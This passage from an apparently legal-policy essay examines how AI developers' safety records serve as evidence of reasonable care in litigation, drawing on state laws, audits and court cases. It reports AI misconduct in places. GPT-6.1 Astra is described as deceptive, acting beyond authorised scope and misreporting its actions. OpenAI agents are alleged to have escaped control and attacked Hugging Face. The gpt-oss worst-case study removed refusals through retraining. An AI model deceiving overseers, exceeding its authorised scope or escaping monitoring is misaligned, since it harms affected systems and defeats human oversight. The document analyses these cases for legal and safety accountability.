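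Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley took the opposite approach in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Congress has passed neither bill, and both will lapse if it doesn't pass them before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Congress could also change the value of a developer's records by overriding state law with federal law, which is called preemption. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have since put forward a bipartisan federal AI bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the bill in June 2026 but doubted its prospects.

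If a federal preemption clause overrode only state AI safety statutes, developers could lose defenses such as the one in Texas, while the hospital could still sue for negligence. If the clause also overrode state injury claims and Congress put no federal claim in their place, developers would have immunity without having to document any care.

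## What a safety record must show to count as reasonable care

Illinois SB 3444 would have protected a developer that published safety documents and followed them, however weak the documents were. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury judges what the documents prove, and no court has yet set out what a frontier developer's record should contain. A developer can rely on its engineers' testimony instead of a record, but the injury may come years after the developer published a model's weights, when those engineers have left and remember little.

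The table lists eight criteria for a useful record. American negligence law does not require a defendant to meet any of them to win, so "settled" refers only to the legal rule behind a criterion.

| What the record should show | Legal status |
|---|---|
| The company made it before the decision | Settled: courts judge conduct by what the company knew or should have known at the time |
| It covers this model and this kind of harm | Settled: courts ask whether a precaution addressed the risk at issue |
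| The tests could have failed | Proposal, though it affects how much a jury believes the results |
| The company considered alternatives, including delay and staged release | Settled for safer designs and precautions; disputed for the decision to release at all |
| What risk remained | A duty for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act from December 2027; a proposal in US negligence law |
| Who made the decision | Proposal |
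| The safeguards worked in practice | Settled for data security under the GDPR; ordinary evidence in US courts |
| Someone outside the company checked | Compulsory for large developers in Illinois from 2028; otherwise mostly a proposal |

### The reasons for each criterion

A company can use a risk assessment written after an injury to explain its decision, but cannot use it to prove that anyone weighed the risk beforehand. The company should therefore keep the dated original of each assessment and add later corrections separately.

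The record also has to cover the kind of harm that occurred. In the hospital's case, a thorough study of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon does not show that the company took care to prevent network break-ins. Tests of an earlier version count only if the company can explain why its later changes did not matter.

A test is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed it. Suppose one in ten of a company's new models has a serious flaw. If a test catches 80 percent of flawed models and never rejects a sound one, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being flawed. If the test passes every model, the chance is still 10 percent. A company can show that its test was real by recording in advance which result would stop the release.

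Companies can also keep bad results out of their safety records by not looking for them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found formal compliance that hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They want NIST's AI framework to warn against this pattern and to require developers to document their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them.

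Those reasons matter because nobody can apply Hand's formula without knowing which precautions were possible. For a new model, the possible precautions include waiting for more tests and releasing in stages, first to selected testers, then to customers on the developer's own servers, and finally as downloadable weights. The developer can still withdraw the model after any stage except the last.

No developer can remove every risk from a general-purpose model, so a record that mentions no remaining risk is hard to believe. A company that states the remaining risk must also explain why it accepted that risk. A named decision-maker can later testify to that explanation, and is less likely to assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem. New York's frontier AI law, as the governor signed it, required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, according to National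 Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

Evidence that safeguards worked has to come from the period when the company relied on them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosure, adds that the company then raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk. A description of the classifier would have looked the same throughout those eleven months, so only logs or regular checks could have revealed the gap.

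Outside verification is valuable because the company's own staff have reasons to want the release to go ahead. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software standards require developers to document their work so that the authorities can trace and audit it. They argue that this requirement has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability.

### What an irreversible release adds

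A developer that publishes a model's weights needs three more things in its safety record. None is a settled legal requirement, but each follows from the rule that more serious risks require more care.

The developer should test the most harmful version of the model that someone else could create by modifying it. Tests of the original mostly measure safeguards that an attacker can remove, though this matters less for a hosted model.

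A company should also set its limit for release before it sees the test results. It might decide in March not to publish a model if a retrained copy can break into a simulated hospital network in more than 5 percent of attempts. If the June result is 8 percent and the company raises the limit to 10 percent, the limit is no longer evidence of care unless the company had a good technical reason to change it. If the limit turns out to be too high, a publisher cannot correct the mistake after release as a host can.

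Finally, the developer should explain why a reversible form of release would not have served its purpose. Some users need the weights themselves. For example, a hospital may want to run a model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building, and researchers may need to study the parameters. A general statement that openness promotes innovation does not justify publishing a particular model, because it would apply to any model, however dangerous.

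### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could before releasing them. The company imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

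The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

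| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large, partly because the model stopped refusing | Small and within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's own tests, worse on the rest | No better on any test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the strongest | No comparison |
| Compared with human experts | Better at long written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No comparison |

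In the simulated networks, every model failed every attack unless the researchers gave it hints. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the retrained model matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points.

OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss would be a strong record on several of the criteria if somebody sued over an attack carried out with the model. The researchers tested a nearly final version and say the results contributed to the decision to release it. They addressed two specific kinds of harm and used OpenAI's own best training methods against its model. A bad result was a real possibility in biology, because OpenAI had already treated its ChatGPT Agent product as "High" in that field. The researchers also openly concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was available.

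The record gives weaker evidence of care in the decision to publish gpt-oss. The study compares gpt-oss with other models, but it does not compare publishing the model with hosting it or delaying its release, and it leaves the final judgment of risk to a wider process within the company. A court would want the documents from that process, including those that show who approved the release and why a hosted service would not have been enough. The "High" level existed beforehand, but OpenAI defined it in words, so somebody still had to decide what counted as "meaningful" help. SecureBio contributed tests but did not audit the decision.

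Wallace and colleagues acknowledge their tests' limits. Their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones, and some results have margins of error of several percentage points. On the other hand, the researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

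The legal value of that comparison is uncertain. If criminals could have carried out the same attack with a rival model, the developer can argue that its release did not cause the injury. But if five developers each publish a model that scores four points higher than the previous one, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the fifth model scores 20 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and conclude that developers should consider the total risk as well as the increase. A record that covers only the increase would not give a jury the total risk, which is the more important figure.

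### Whether filtered training data was a cheap precaution

A plaintiff might argue that OpenAI should have kept dangerous biology out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), released in the same month as gpt-oss, reported strong results from doing so. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version they then used a small classifier to pick out the harmless ones to keep. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training.

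The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. None of the defenses the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

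OpenAI had already taken a milder version of this precaution. It filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues checked the effect of the cut by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without it. They found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, and concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

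The two findings are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged and tested small models mainly on specialist knowledge. OpenAI reduced some of the datasets used to train a much larger model, gpt-oss, and also tested its ability to solve laboratory problems. A large model may be able to work out answers that a small one has to remember, so strict filtering might not have worked as well on gpt-oss.

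The timing also favors OpenAI. The study came out after gpt-oss was trained, so it is poor evidence that a reasonable developer would have used strict filtering then. A company that starts training a model at the end of 2026 will have had more than a year to consider it. The computation required is a weak excuse for not filtering, because the filter reads each document once, and for a larger model trained on the same text it would take an even smaller share of the total computation.

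The more serious drawback of filtering is the loss of useful knowledge, such as material on viruses that vaccine researchers need. A developer that decides not to filter should record how much knowledge it expected filtering to remove, preferably based on an experiment. A biology filter would make no difference in the hospital's case, so Moonshot's filter against hacking is a closer comparison.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod disaster

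A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It explains why a release is acceptable, which test results alone do not. The nuclear, rail and military aviation industries have long used safety cases, and Kierans and colleagues think that better catalogs of AI risks now make it easier to adapt the method to AI.

For a model like the one in the hospital example, the main claim might be that publishing the weights will not materially help criminals disable a hospital. The developer would divide it into smaller claims that it can check:

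1. Even after retraining, the model cannot complete an attack on a realistic hospital network.
2. The retraining in the tests was at least as good as what a criminal group could afford.
3. The simulated network was no harder to attack than a real hospital's.
4. Better tools are unlikely to change these results while the model remains useful to criminals.

The main claim fails if any supporting claim fails. Each supporting claim needs its own evidence, so gaps are easy to find. For example, a developer with excellent evidence for the first claim but none for the third has tested its model against a network that may be nothing like the hospital's.

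The method can also fail badly. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. Over the previous few years, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but presented the task as complete. An independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, did not check the work properly. Haddon-Cave concluded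 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

The Nimrod safety case would have met several of the criteria on paper. It predated the accident, covered the right aircraft and had an outside reviewer. But it was written to support a conclusion already reached. An AI developer could make the same mistake by arguing that a new model is safe because earlier ones caused no disasters, even though the new model may have abilities they lacked. The developer can reduce this risk by assigning someone competent to argue against the release and recording what it did about each objection.

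### What three states make developers publish

California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish some of what a good record would contain. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and place their main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
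| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

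A framework explains how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for it, reduces it and protects unreleased weights. The report that accompanies a model summarizes the results and how far outside evaluators took part. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, if a developer removes sensitive details from this report, Illinois also requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. The original could be valuable evidence in a lawsuit over weights published several years earlier.

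New York's law was stricter when the governor signed it in December 2025. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required annual audits and test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* reports that later amendments brought the text close to California's and replaced safety duties with transparency duties. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of the audit requirement to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The original requirement for repeatable tests would have been the most useful to a court, because another expert could have checked the developer's results directly.

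Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must describe every significant departure from the rules. The developer then publishes a redacted copy with a summary. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, though an injured person could offer the published findings as evidence in a negligence case.

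Voluntary audits may begin sooner. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

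Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the labs' pledges to hire auditors are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Hiring an auditor is therefore very weak evidence of care until the auditor has checked something. Controls on a model's behavior do little about criminals who retrain published weights.

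### Why passing an audit may prove little

The Illinois audit tests whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether the framework was good enough. For example, a company could promise to test each new model by asking it to write an intrusion program. If the model refused, the company could publish the weights, and an auditor would correctly confirm that the company had kept its promise. Criminals could then train the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the company would have passed the audit with a test that missed the main danger.

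Some promises are too vague for an auditor to test. The NYU center quotes one developer's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which the developer cannot break whether or not it consults anyone. The center wants developers to publish concrete commitments, and it wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks.

Industry groups including NetChoice opposed the Illinois requirement as premature, because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The center replies that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop them. That answer is reasonable for auditors and methods but weaker for standards, because experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe enough. The EU's Code of Practice, which also lets developers set their own limits, has a similar weakness.

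An audit of whether a company kept its promises is still useful because it can show that the company ran its tests and maintained its safeguards, which an injured person would struggle to discover. To judge whether those precautions were adequate, the auditor would also have to compare the company's thresholds with those of its competitors, repeat important tests and look for risks that the framework omits.

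### Anthropic's report on the speed of its research

Reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have begun to examine whether a company's conclusions are sound. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. An audit of compliance alone could have missed this, because a company can produce every document it promised and still support its conclusions poorly.

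The next report, in August, had a more specific problem. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the reason for the increase. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold if it either observes or expects such progress.

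The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports more uncertainty in the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

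METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report therefore understated the acceleration of R&D where it mattered most, although its statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate.

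The measurements are too uncertain to show firmly whether a threshold has been crossed. In METR's later analysis, benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. If a company's threshold is a doubling of that rate, its record should give both the estimate and the range, and the company should decide beforehand what to do if the range includes the threshold. For an irreversible release, the cautious rule is to treat the threshold as crossed in that case.

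How much a reviewer can check depends on access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff saw scores for unreleased models and questioned Anthropic's researchers over eleven weeks. But METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. A court could order Anthropic to produce the evidence and could keep it confidential, so these redactions would weaken the record less in a lawsuit than in public.

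### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

An accurate record is still of little use if the company would have released the model anyway. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in fields including software engineering and cybersecurity.

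*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorized and whether it accurately reported its own actions. OpenAI gave up a launch that was a few weeks away, and such a costly decision is good evidence that these tests could stop a release. If OpenAI were later sued over a different model that had passed the same tests, it could cite that decision to argue that they were a real check on release. The plaintiff would ask whether the tests covered the harm in question. Tests of an agent's honesty would be little help in a case about criminals whose model did exactly what they wanted.

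The public explanation for cancelling Astra's launch does not show whether OpenAI set its threshold before it saw the test results. A threshold written down before the tests would be better evidence than the announcement, because a company can cancel a launch for commercial reasons and say it did so for safety. OpenAI could also have withdrawn Astra after release, because the model would have run on OpenAI's own servers. A developer cannot recall weights once it publishes them, so its record should show that an equally disappointing result would have stopped publication.

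## How safety records are used in court, for and against the developer

Once a lawsuit begins, a developer's opponents can usually obtain its safety records, question the people who wrote them and read the most damaging sentences to a jury.

Suppose a company's safety team retrains a copy of a new model to attack a simulated hospital network, and the copy succeeds in 3 of 50 attempts. In an assessment dated March 3, the team recommends two more months of testing. On March 20 a vice president approves immediate publication of the weights, writing that network defenders need the model and that criminals already have similar tools. In November, criminals use a retrained copy to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues for negligence.

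### Disclosure and privilege

In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In federal court, discovery covers anything relevant to a claim or defense, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. The hospital would ask for the assessment, its drafts and the messages in which staff discussed it. The judge could limit who sees trade secrets or attack techniques, but the company would normally still have to hand over the documents.

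The public may eventually see some safety records too. In December 2026 a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The judge ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Those records were a user's chats, and a developer would have a better case for keeping a working attack method secret.

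A company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant material. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything relating to the intrusion. If a company deliberately destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavorable.

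The company might try to withhold the March assessment under the attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to what a company's employees told its lawyers, but held that it does not cover the underlying facts. Even if the assessment were privileged, the hospital could ask the engineers under oath how many attacks had succeeded.

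A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. It rarely covers documents the party would have needed anyway. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant write a report. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit.

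The March assessment is an easier case because its purpose was to help the company decide whether to publish. Copying a lawyer on it would not make it legal advice. A separate memo in which the lawyer estimated the company's liability would probably be privileged.

A developer that uses its care as a defense may also have to disclose the records of that care. In *Wellpoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997), a California appeals court held that an employer who defends itself by showing that it properly investigated a worker's complaint cannot use privilege to stop the worker from examining how good the investigation was. By the same reasoning, the company in the hospital's case could not tell the jury that it had studied the risk thoroughly and then refuse to produce the study.

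### Admission and expert testimony

A document that the hospital obtains is not automatically evidence at trial. The rule against hearsay generally excludes statements made out of court if a party offers them to prove that they are true. The hospital can still use the assessment against the company because it is the company's own statement. If the company wants to use the assessment in its own defense, it would normally have to prove that the document is a business record, meaning that staff wrote it at the time, as a regular practice and in the ordinary course of business.

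The timing and purpose of a record affect whether the jury sees it. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railroad introduce its engineer's account of a crossing accident, because such reports were useful mainly in litigation, not in running trains. An assessment the company writes before every release has a good chance of qualifying as a business record. The company could also offer the March assessment to show what the vice president had read before deciding, whether or not its results were accurate.

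Jurors would need help interpreting a retraining experiment, so both sides would call experts. In federal court, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. The hospital's expert might point out that 50 attempts is a small sample, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. The company's expert might reply that the simulated network had no staff defending it, so real attacks would fail more often. If the company had archived the model and the test setup, either expert could repeat the experiment.

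### How the same page helps both sides

A safety assessment proves that the company studied the danger and therefore knew about it. The company can present the assessment as evidence of care, but doing so also gives the jury evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

| Issue | The company's argument | The hospital's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | It tested for the right kind of attack before publishing | Its own staff proposed an affordable precaution, and it refused |
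| Foreseeability | Three successes in 50 made a real attack seem unlikely | It knew that the model could break into a hospital |
| Causation | Two more months of testing might have changed nothing | More testing would have led it to hold the model back |
| Punitive damages | A senior manager weighed the risk in good faith | A senior manager knowingly exposed hospitals to it |

Which side benefits more depends largely on the vice president's note. If the vice president explained there why two more months would have taught the company little, the recommendation to wait looks like one reasonable opinion among several. If the vice president mentioned only a competitor's launch date, the recommendation becomes the hospital's best exhibit.

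If the company had done no assessment, the hospital could argue that a reasonable developer would have tested for this attack. The hospital would then have to prove what that test would have found, while the company could not show that it had considered the risk. Having no record would help the company most on punitive damages, because it is harder to prove that managers consciously ignored a danger nobody had described to them.

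### Repairs after the injury

American law keeps some evidence of safety work from being used against the developer. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a safety measure after an injury, and the measure would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission of fault.

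If, after a user's death, a chatbot company added an automatic handoff to a crisis counselor, the user's family could not cite the new feature in a federal trial as proof that the old version was defective. The family could cite it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the company that such a handoff was technically impossible.

The rule does not protect the March assessment, because the company wrote it before the attack on the hospital and it was a warning rather than a repair. The rule also does not necessarily protect an investigation after the attack. Several federal appeals courts have held that a study of what went wrong is not a remedial measure, so plaintiffs can use its findings even though they cannot use the repair that followed. One example is *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), which concerned tests of a helicopter part after a crash.

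The protection also depends on when each person was injured. If a company adds a safeguard in June, it counts as a later repair for someone injured in May, but not for someone injured in July. When many people sue over the same chatbot, one family may therefore be able to use evidence that another cannot.

California's version of the rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that it does not apply to strict product liability. Families who sue a chatbot company in a California court for both negligence and strict liability may be able to show the jury the company's later improvements, at least for the strict liability claims.

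Rule 407 gives a developer of published weights little protection, because the developer can repair so little.

### The Raine family's claims about shortened testing

Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life in April 2025, after months of talking with ChatGPT, including about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their case relies heavily on OpenAI's own documents and statements by its staff. OpenAI denies responsibility, and the claims described here are allegations.

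In the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, prepared in October 2025, the parents allege that Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, one day before a Google event. Citing press reports, they say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They also quote an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

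The parents then compare two sets of test scores that OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next major model, GPT-5. When testers asked GPT-4o one harmful question at a time, it handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100 percent of cases. In conversations with several exchanges, the figure was 73.5 percent. The parents infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing it, although people use ChatGPT for long conversations.

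This is the more damaging of the two claims about testing. If OpenAI asked only single questions, several more months of the same test might have produced the same perfect score, and OpenAI could argue that the shortened schedule made no difference to Adam. The parents answer that a longer process would have left time to find the right test. However, the 73.5 percent figure dates from after Adam's death, so it is evidence of what a better test could have revealed but does not prove that OpenAI knew of the failure in May 2024.

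To prove what OpenAI knew, the parents rely on a post the company published the day they sued. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The rule on later measures should not exclude that sentence, because the post describes earlier knowledge and is not a repair. But the sentence gives no date, and the parents themselves allege that OpenAI learned of the problem either during the shortened tests or in the following months. Any internal messages revealed in discovery would matter more than the post.

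Both sides can also use OpenAI's published instructions for its models. From 2022 the company told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content about self-harm. Shortly before GPT-4o's release, it replaced that rule with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health. The same instruction required the model to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. The family's lawyers wrote in a press summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), that the changes moved their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. OpenAI can present the same text as a deliberate attempt to respond to people in distress without turning them away.

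According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued in its response that Adam broke the terms of use and worked around the safety filters, and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. The referrals are evidence that a safeguard worked. The parents can answer that the referrals also show how often the system recognized a crisis, and that it continued the conversation each time. OpenAI also described his use as "unforeseeable", according to LexisNexis. That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's instructions and tests for precisely this subject.

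OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted selectively and that it had given the court fuller transcripts under seal. In an update that December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Later plaintiffs have adopted the Raines' argument. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from June, also claims that OpenAI cut testing to one week. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court was coordinating 33 suits against the company by December 1, 2026. Evidence about one release decision could affect dozens of cases.

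OpenAI has also argued that it could not have foreseen a user's violence. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Because that argument concerns one user's plans, general tests of how a model responds to violent users would not disprove it, but records showing that staff had seen the gunman's conversations might.

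### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

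Much of the evidence for that claim comes from OpenAI. The state cites nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number shows that OpenAI monitored its agents well enough to count failures, at least in retrospect. Only the incidents that OpenAI knew about before the July attack can help show that the attack was foreseeable, and the complaint's opening summary does not date them.

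The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. A company may have been careless if it missed a warning, or reckless if it saw the warning and continued. Dated monitoring logs would help a court decide which happened.

The state is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. It is not suing for negligence. If the state proves that OpenAI promised strict monitoring and did not provide it, a policy that might have been evidence of care in a negligence case would be evidence of deception.

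Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of losses and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. It would be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading assurance.

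OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It took these steps after the attack, so they may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but they cannot show that OpenAI was careful in July. The company also objected that the state was singling it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. A court might accept that as evidence of the state of the art, but the state can use the same statement to argue that the danger was well known.

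The two sides also disagree about disclosure. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. If OpenAI relies on its internal precautions at trial, it will have trouble withholding records of those precautions from the state.

### How jurors react to a company that weighed costs against lives

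Companies that weighed costs against harm in writing, as Hand's formula suggests, have fared badly with juries. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The economist Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's analysis of fire risks and the cost of changing the design.

The plaintiffs' best-known exhibit was a 1973 memo by Edward Ivey, a General Motors engineer. He valued a life at $200,000 and calculated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 per car. The plaintiffs said a safer design would have cost $8.59 per car. The change was not worth making on Ivey's figures, but it would have been if he had valued a life at $2 million, which would have raised the cost of the deaths to about $24 per car. The judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

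In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested whether jurors punish companies for analyzing risk. Almost 500 jury-eligible people each read about a car accident. The accounts varied whether and how the company had analyzed the risk before deciding against a safety improvement. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, and overall, companies that had weighed risks against costs faced them more often. Companies that followed government practice and placed a higher value on life received larger penalties, apparently because jurors used the higher figure as a starting point for their awards.

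The result does not mean jurors dislike all safety research. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the result should surprise nobody after the scandal over the Ford Pinto, which Ford declined to make safer for $11 per car. Jurors may object to a company trading other people's lives for its own savings, even if an economist would approve of the calculation. A later experiment described in Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* found that the size of awards depended partly on how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

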